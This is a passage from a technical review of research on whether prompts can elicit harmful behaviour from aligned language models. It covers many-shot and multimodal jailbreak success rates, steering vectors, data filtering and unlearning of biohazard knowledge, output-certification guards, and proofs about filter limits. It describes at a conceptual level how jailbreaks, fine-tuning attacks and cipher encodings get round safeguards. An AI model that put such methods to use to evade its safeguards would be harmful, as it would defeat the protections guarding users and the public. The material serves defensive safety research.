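Their result does not refute Theorem 1. Bayes' rule holds for any probability distribution over whole texts, and the theorem lets the components depend on the order of sentences, as real authors' writing does. The martingale test applies only when order is irrelevant. But the result is evidence against formulas that treat n examples as n interchangeable updates, such as Arora and colleagues'. The drift could also affect long answers, because a model that drifts as it processes its own output may not keep up the behaviour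 that a prompt started, or may show it more strongly.

In *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues accept that language models systematically violate the martingale property, but argue that the models perform optimally by information-theoretic measures of how well they predict on average. A model can predict almost as well as an ideal Bayesian on average and still give answers that depend on the order of its examples. Average performance therefore doesn't settle whether a behaviour can be prompted, because someone looking for a bad response can choose the order that suits them.

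### Personas and the rate of evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) connects a model's response to context with its internal activity. It studies prompting together with steering, which adds vectors to that activity, as in representation engineering. The vector for a persona is the network's average activity on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set.

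They propose that the log-odds of a persona are a sum of three parts:

- the starting log-odds,
- an amount proportional to the strength of the steering,
- an amount proportional to N^(1−η), where N is the number of examples in the prompt.

Steering therefore changes the starting weight, and examples add evidence. Their exponent follows the same pattern as Wolf and colleagues' relaxed distinguishability condition, with η below 1.

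Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with checks on two other open models of similar size. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, three on the "dark" personality traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and two on forms of nihilism. The prompts held up to 128 examples. As examples were added, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Steering shifted this S-shaped curve by a predictable amount. When the researchers predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.98.

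This is the best evidence so far that something inside a model behaves like the log-odds of a persona, and that prompts and internal vectors both add to it. If a steering vector of fixed strength only subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds, a longer prompt can cancel it, just as it cancels a lower starting weight. That would weaken Wolf and colleagues' hope that steering might succeed where training fails.

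However, the held-out data covered new steering strengths, not longer prompts, so the high correlation does not show that the formula would hold at 1,000 examples. Bigelow and colleagues also applied their account to a task in which they had scrambled the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, so the model had to learn a mapping it was unlikely to have learned before. If the same formula describes both cases, a good fit cannot show whether a prompt revived an existing behaviour or taught a new one.

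The persona questions also cannot distinguish a lower starting weight from a correction at every prompt. The two have the same effect on a component that shows its behaviour almost every time, and in these questions the probability of the matching answer rises to nearly 100 per cent.

### Safe and harmful modes in newer models

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the same idea to models that accept both images and text. They assume that an aligned model has a harmful mode and a safe mode, and that harmful examples in the prompt raise the weight w of the harmful mode by Bayes' rule. Their Proposition 1 gives the probability of a harmful response as

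p_s + (p_h − p_s) w,

where p_h and p_s are the probabilities of harm in the harmful and safe modes. If p_s is 2 per cent and p_h is 60 per cent, no prompt can raise the probability of harm above 60 per cent.

The proof is one line of standard probability, and the substantive part is the assumption that p_h and p_s are constants, unaffected by the context and the same for every request, however mild or extreme. This rules out a harmful mode that behaves better after some prompts. Zhang and colleagues also assume that alignment lowers only the starting weight, but their experiments do not test this because they do not compare base models with aligned ones.

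To check whether there are two modes, they collected the internal states of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as it responded in different contexts, and grouped the states into clusters. Two clusters scored better than one, three or four on a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. But if most responses either refuse or comply, we would expect two clusters whatever the mechanism behind them. The theorem requires a component to have a fixed weight over whole texts, which clusters of internal states do not show.

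They also fitted a logistic curve to some of their results and used it to predict the others. The predictions were good, with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. But the fitted curve runs from 0 to 100 per cent rather than from p_s to p_h, so it does not test the ceiling in Proposition 1.

Their success rates give an estimate of how much evidence each example supplied. The table shows the rates for text prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B and on GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, along with the log-odds calculated from them. The rates without examples are already high because the request itself was part of an attack.

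| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | Log-odds | GPT-5.4 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | −1.30 | 10.8% | −2.11 |
| 4 | 43.5% | −0.26 | 29.2% | −0.89 |
| 8 | 53.1% | 0.12 | 35.7% | −0.59 |
| 12 | 61.7% | 0.48 | 46.9% | −0.12 |

The first four examples add about 0.3 nats each, and the next eight only about 0.1 each. This slowdown agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that evidence accumulates ever more slowly, and not with the constant rate in Zhang and colleagues' simplest formula. Both rates are also far below the 5 to 20 nats per sentence that Wolf and colleagues suggest. At 5 nats each, four examples would have raised the log-odds by 20 and made harm practically certain.

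Part of the difference comes from averaging over many requests. If the model began misbehaving on half of them after two examples and on the other half after twenty, the average rate would stay near 50 per cent in between, even though its behaviour on each request changed abruptly. The examples also were not sampled from the model's own ill-behaved component, which would produce the most efficient prompts. Even so, the short prompt lengths that Theorem 1 gives for β = 5 or 20 are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary examples change these models' behaviour.

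Harmless examples had the opposite effect, as expected from the results on protective prompts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, adding four harmless examples to four harmful ones lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on whether the attack used text, images or both. For GPT-5.4 the drop was 1 to 6 points, and a 1-point drop is within the noise. When Zhang and colleagues spread eight harmful examples over several turns of a conversation with Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 4 to 6 points lower than with the same examples in a single prompt. They take this as a sign that only the total evidence matters, which is roughly true here, though the arrangement seems to have had a small effect.

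### Measurements that would settle the two questions

A developer with full access to a current frontier model could test directly whether it responds like a mixture. They would train an ill-behaved copy, have it write texts of several hundred sentences, and add up, sentence by sentence, how much more probable each text is under the copy than under the original, in nats. If the copy is close to a true component of the mixture, the total must level off. A plateau at 40 nats would suggest a starting weight of about e⁻⁴⁰, or one in 2 × 10¹⁷. If the total instead keeps growing by even half a nat per sentence, it gains 250 nats over 500 sentences, and the copy cannot be a component with a fixed weight.

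From the same data, the developer can predict how often the next reply should be bad, because the texts' probabilities at each length imply a weight for the ill-behaved component. The developer can then compare that prediction with sampled replies. If the weight is 99 per cent but only one reply in five is bad, either the component behaves better than the theorem requires or the model does not update on the user's text as Bayes' rule prescribes. Shuffling the sentences would show how much their order matters, and training a second copy on harmless statements in the same style would show how much of the effect is imitation.

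The developer could test whether training changed only the starting weight by giving the base model and the aligned model identical bad prompts, sampling whole responses, and having a reliable judge mark the harmful ones. The developer would have to lengthen the prompts until the base model's rate of harm stops rising, and choose a behaviour for which that rate levels off well below 100 per cent. The test takes a moderate amount of sampling. About 400 responses at each prompt length are enough to measure the log-odds of harm with a standard error of 0.1 when the rate of harm is near one half, but about 10,000 are needed when it is 1 per cent.

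The gap in log-odds between the two models could also narrow and then level off above zero. That would mean that training both lowered the starting weight and corrected the responses at every prompt. Arora and colleagues' fits for harmful requests suggest that this happened in Llama 3.1 8B.

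## Whether removing a behaviour does better than reweighting it

Arora and colleagues' fits suggest that alignment training corrected Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests by only about 2 nats, so developers have good reason to seek something stronger. Wolf and colleagues' 2023 theorem seems to favour removal, because the guaranteed prompt length becomes infinite only when the ill-behaved component's starting weight (α) is exactly zero. Developers can try to keep a behaviour out of the training data, remove it from the model afterwards, counteract it inside the network while the model runs, or block it at the output. Only blocking can produce a probability of exactly zero. The other methods must violate one of the theorem's conditions, and some do this much better than others.

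### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered out biology that is fairly harmless in itself but stands in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

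The filter had two stages. First, a simple text search flagged training documents that contained several key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of training documents passed without further checks. Second, a small classifier could review the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The stronger version skipped this review and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only and dropped 5 per cent of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

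Always picking the longest answer in WMDP-Bio gets 46 per cent right, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version, with no apparent loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

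O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subject. This is a harder test than the one in the theorems, where the adversary only prompts the model and leaves its weights unchanged. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is only about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and one attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to be limited by a lack of good data instead, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

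The conditions of the 2023 theorem plausibly fail when a model lacks the relevant facts. A model that guesses among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so correct answers have a non-negligible probability. But the model has no component that consistently gives correct answers, so a prompt has nothing to favour. This resembles the memoryless source described earlier, whose rate of bad sentences no prompt can change. Prompts with 16 example questions and answers raised the filtered models' scores somewhat when the models could see the answer options, but had much less effect when they could not. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern when they manipulated the models' internal activity directly, and suspect that the models were learning tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

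### When the prompt supplies what is missing

The filtered models can still use the knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because filtering had not affected their ability to read a passage and answer questions about it.

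Taken literally, this means that some prompts can still elicit the behaviour after filtering. This is less serious than an ordinary jailbreak, though, because whoever wrote the prompt already had the information. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find harmful text with a web search tool, a person could find it with the same tool. The model may still help by explaining the text or combining several sources, which a test with the answer in a single abstract does not measure.

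Circuit breaking, which further trains the network to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, partly closes this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even with the abstract in the prompt. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that misinformation would be harder to undo than ignorance. This did not clearly help and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit the format of the questions.

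The main uncertainty is scale. The models are small by current standards, had no chat training, and reached only about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio even without filtering. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had learned, and these experiments cannot show how often that would happen. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work. They also note that by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

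### Why rudeness is harder to filter than virology

Filtering works far less well for dispositions, such as a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 projects, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes less robust to prompt attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour still elicited it.

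Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to dispositions but not to precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text. A model cannot deduce an experimental result from unrelated text, but it may well be able to produce an insult from quarrels in novels, reports of insults and its general command of English. Deceit is probably even harder to filter out, because a model that can follow a detective story has to represent what a liar would say. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses by filtering facts and dispositions from the same training data and comparing the results.

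The theorem helps to explain the difference. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a component's starting weight, α, is proportional to its share of the training text. A filter that catches 99 per cent of hostile writing then divides the hostile component's α by 100, which adds only ln(100)/β to the guaranteed prompt length, or about one sentence at β = 5. If the model can learn hostility from the remaining 1 per cent, the filter has only reweighted it. The same filtering may remove a specific fact entirely, because the remaining 1 per cent of its mentions may be too few for the model to learn it.

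### Making a model forget

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover a problem only afterwards. The developer can then try unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose a capability it already has. One common method lowers the probability the model gives to text about the unwanted subject while training it to keep its performance on everything else. Another makes the model's predictions about that subject as close to uniform as possible.

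Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much a perfect version of this could achieve. They trained a small network on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second network of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual network had forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both networks on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

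This is strong evidence that unlearning leaves traces in the weights, but it does not show that a prompt can reach them. The theorems concern only the probabilities a model assigns to text. If two networks gave identical probabilities after every prompt, no prompt could make one likelier than the other to produce Korean, whatever their weights contained. But a low average divergence does not establish that they match at every prompt. An average of 0.001 nats is compatible with a divergence of 1,000 nats in one context out of a million. Unlearning thus has the same weakness as reward training, which is that it corrects the model on only a sample of prompts, and someone looking for Korean can try others.

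O'Brien and colleagues found an even clearer sign of hidden knowledge when they fine-tuned circuit-broken models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. This tuning had no biological purpose, yet the safeguard quickly stopped working and the models' scores on the biology questions rose. Text unrelated to biology can hardly have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge must already have been in them. The filtered models' scores did not change.

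### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues derive their remedy from their third network. They apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions. This is distillation, which developers already use to make cheaper versions of their models. The new network learns what the unlearned model still does, but not abilities that remain in that model's weights without showing in its predictions. In some of the experiments, the new network relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data.

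The result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic task, one unlearning method left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8 per cent on those it should lose. Another method left it with 80 and 1.3 per cent. Copies of the first model were less resistant to relearning.

Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged version of the unlearned model. Its weights are

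(1 − m) × the old weights + m × s × random noise,

where m controls how much of the old model to discard and s sets the scale of the noise. At m = 0 nothing changes, and at m = s = 1 the network is completely random. Larger values of m made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to restore its useful skills. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training text.

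The evidence is weaker for a realistic task. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the method slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. Some other unlearning methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original training corpus. This explanation is reasonable, but they have not shown that more distillation would fix the problem.

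Distillation doesn't automatically protect against prompts either. A perfect copy gives the same probabilities as the original model, so any prompt that brings out a behaviour in the original also does so in the copy. The copy can be safer only if it fails to learn some of the original's rare behaviour, perhaps because that behaviour never appears in the text used for distillation. This could well happen, but Lee and colleagues measured resistance to further training, not to prompts, so their results don't show whether it does.

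### Steering the network while it runs

Steering leaves the unwanted behaviour in the weights and counteracts it by adding vectors to the network's internal activity. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues only suggested that steering might get around their theorem. In 2024, Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that steering can guarantee good behaviour under certain conditions.

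They score each answer +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is not. Let B₀ be the average score after some prompt without steering, and r the size of the added vectors. The average score with steering is then at least

tanh( Δλr + artanh(B₀) ).

The number λ converts r into the size of the change in the network's final state, which the network uses to compute token probabilities. The margin Δ measures how well that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones.

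For a score of ±1, artanh(B₀) is half the log-odds of an aligned answer, so the bound means steering adds at least 2Δλr to those log-odds. This has the same form as the tilt. The average score rises roughly linearly when the two kinds of answer are about equally likely, then flattens as it approaches +1.

Suppose Δλ is 1 and r is 2.5, so steering adds at least 5 nats. If the unsteered model gives a misaligned answer 75 per cent of the time, the steered model does so at most 2 per cent of the time. But if a prompt has raised the unsteered rate to 99 per cent, the upper limit is 40 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 87 per cent.

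The guarantee requires that a flat boundary separate the final-state directions for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones, and that the added vectors push the state towards the aligned side by at least the margin Δ. Wolf and colleagues argue that this condition is plausible because developers compute steering vectors from the difference between good and bad examples. They also prove a version of the guarantee for imperfect separation. However, the condition has to hold after the attacker's prompt, which may be very unlike the examples used to compute the vectors.

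If the condition holds, then for any given prompt some strength of steering produces an aligned answer. But a developer has to choose the strength, or at least a rule for setting it, before an attacker chooses the prompt, so the attacker can look for one that overcomes it. Once the developer has fixed the vectors, the steered model is a fixed distribution over text, so the 2023 theorem applies to it if it still contains a persistently ill-behaved component. Bigelow and colleagues' finding that steering acts like a change of starting weight suggests that it may still contain one.

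### What steering costs

Adding a vector for one behaviour also disturbs everything else that the network computes. Wolf and colleagues assume that, for a question unrelated to the behaviour, this disturbance raises and lowers the scores of the likeliest answers at random. If the model gives the correct answer with probability P₀ when unsteered, its probability with steering is then at most

P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + k²r²/2) ).

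Here k measures how strongly steering disturbs the answers, and c reflects how loose the bound is. Both combine several constants from the original formula, and c is at most about one half in the paper's results. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely next tokens, so with ten such tokens it holds about 80 per cent of the time.

Near r = 0, this limit falls with the square of r, while alignment improves in proportion to r. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a little steering is worthwhile, because doubling a small r doubles the improvement but quadruples a drop that starts out tiny.

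The experiments support this conclusion better than the theorem does, because an upper bound on helpfulness can prove that strong steering does damage but not that weak steering does little. With P₀ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the bound at r = 2.5 is 0.91, which is above the model's unsteered accuracy, so it is uninformative. At r = 10 the bound is 0.57, which establishes a serious loss.

Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions mainly on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the aligned chat version towards them. The average score followed the predicted S-shaped curve in every case, and a steering strength of r = 2.5 was enough to change its sign. The same vectors lowered accuracy on questions in fields such as international law and medical genetics, though only slightly at that strength. Performance on programming tasks was also best near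 r = 0.

The guaranteed improvement is smaller than the measured one. The researchers got a Δλ of 0.5 to 3 by fitting the formula to the curves, but only 0.1 to 0.4 by estimating it from the separation of answers in the final state. At r = 2.5, these lower values guarantee a gain of 0.5 to 2 nats. The reported tests used harmful instructions and racist statements, but no long prompts designed to overcome the steering. The researchers could also steer the chat model into harmful answers, so its original alignment training had not removed that behaviour.

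### Blocking answers with a second model

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of an unwanted answer for every possible prompt, without assuming anything about how the model responds to context. They try to stop a system with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, from answering anything else.

Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model to the main one. The guide learns only from text within the chosen domain and never sees the user's prompt. When the main model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, the system compares L(y | x), the probability that the main model gave the answer, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives it. If y is N tokens long, the system shows it only when

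L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

The bound follows almost immediately. The system can show y only if it passes the test, which means that the main model had at most a probability of 2^(kN) × G(y) of producing it on any one try. With T tries, the probability that the system shows y is therefore at most

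2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this expression, so nothing the user writes can change the limit. If an attacker makes the main model very likely to give a forbidden answer, the system will reject that answer.

In the medical tests, a threshold of k = 5.35 best separated medical answers from others. At this threshold, each token multiplies the bound by about 41 times the probability the guide gives that token. The table shows the bound for a single try.

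| Length of the answer | Guide gives each token 1 in 100 | Guide gives each token 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 7 per cent | 7 in 100,000 |
| 10 tokens | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 20 tokens | 2 in 10⁸ | 2 in 10²⁸ |

The bound gives little protection for short answers. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 10, as it might for ordinary medical text, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the output, as the developer wants for good answers.

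This method avoids the 2023 theorem's conclusion for behaviour outside the domain, but not for bad behaviour within it. Emde and colleagues accept that it probably cannot align a model and can only "shush" it. Outside the domain, a prompt may still bring the ill-behaved component's weight close to 1, but the system discards that component's typical answers and declines to reply, so its average score no longer stays below the badness level. Within the domain, a component that gives dangerous medical advice in ordinary medical language would pass the test, because the guide may not be able to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A similar problem arises because the guide doesn't take the prompt into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of the reply "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about showers.

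### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The bound applies to one exact answer at a time, but a harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Adding the bounds for all forbidden answers of N tokens gives a limit of 2^(kN) × T × G(F), where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. For 20 tokens and k = 5.35, this limit is below 1 only if G(F) is less than about 6 × 10⁻³³. Nobody can check a probability that small by sampling, and Emde and colleagues say that the sum is intractable in practice.

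Emde and colleagues report the highest bound among a finite set of forbidden test answers. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ means that no answer in the test set can appear with a probability above 10⁻⁵, whatever the prompt. The system could still go off topic more than once in 100,000 responses, because there are many possible forbidden answers. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second could keep forbidden answers to about one a year with a certificate of 10⁻⁹. That calculation is right for a single answer, but if 10,000 forbidden answers were all at the limit, the service could produce about 3,000 of them a year.

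For their medical system, they combined Llama 3 8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. The forbidden answers came from general questions on subjects such as geography. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ required the system to refuse 15 per cent of good medical answers when it had one try. They also measured how often the system both knew the answer to a question from PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, and would have been allowed to give it:

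| Certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Under the stricter certificate, the system loses about a third of its correct answers. Allowing more tries recovers some of them and weakens the bound only in proportion to T, the number of tries. A hospital or a bank might accept these losses in exchange for a guarantee. The method is much less suitable for a general assistant, because its domain includes nearly every subject.

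### Proofs that filters cannot work

Other theorists have argued that no filter can reliably block harmful content. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless that set contains every possible behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't identify every harmful program that a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, though checking what programs do is very hard in practice too.

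Their second result covers answers of limited length and assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. It also assumes that a filter based on meaning must forbid any transformed version of a forbidden answer that the user knows how to reverse. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, so to be consistent it must forbid the permitted text too. It therefore has to allow everything or forbid everything.

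The logic is sound, but the standard is extreme because it forbids any text that could be a coded version of something harmful under any code, even a weather forecast. A practical filter only has to make such exchanges difficult. Glukhov and colleagues note that real models make mistakes when they transform text, and that an attacker usually doesn't know the forbidden answer in advance and so can't choose a code that turns it into something innocent. Their result also doesn't extend to filters on the user's input, where the instructions for the code would appear.

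*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about filters on both prompts and answers, without relying on unlimited memory. It concludes that filtering harmful content faces significant computational barriers if, as modern cryptography assumes, some problems are too hard for any feasible computer. The argument covers filters that are separate from the model and cannot inspect its inner workings, and the paper infers that safe judgement has to be part of the model itself. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is easy to get past. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed hours instead of minutes to break some recent systems, partly because of separate classifiers.

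VALID is consistent with these results because it limits which strings a system can produce without assessing their meaning. A ciphered answer that looks like random characters would be very improbable under a medical guide, so VALID would almost certainly block it. A coded answer that reads as ordinary medical prose could pass without invalidating the certificate.
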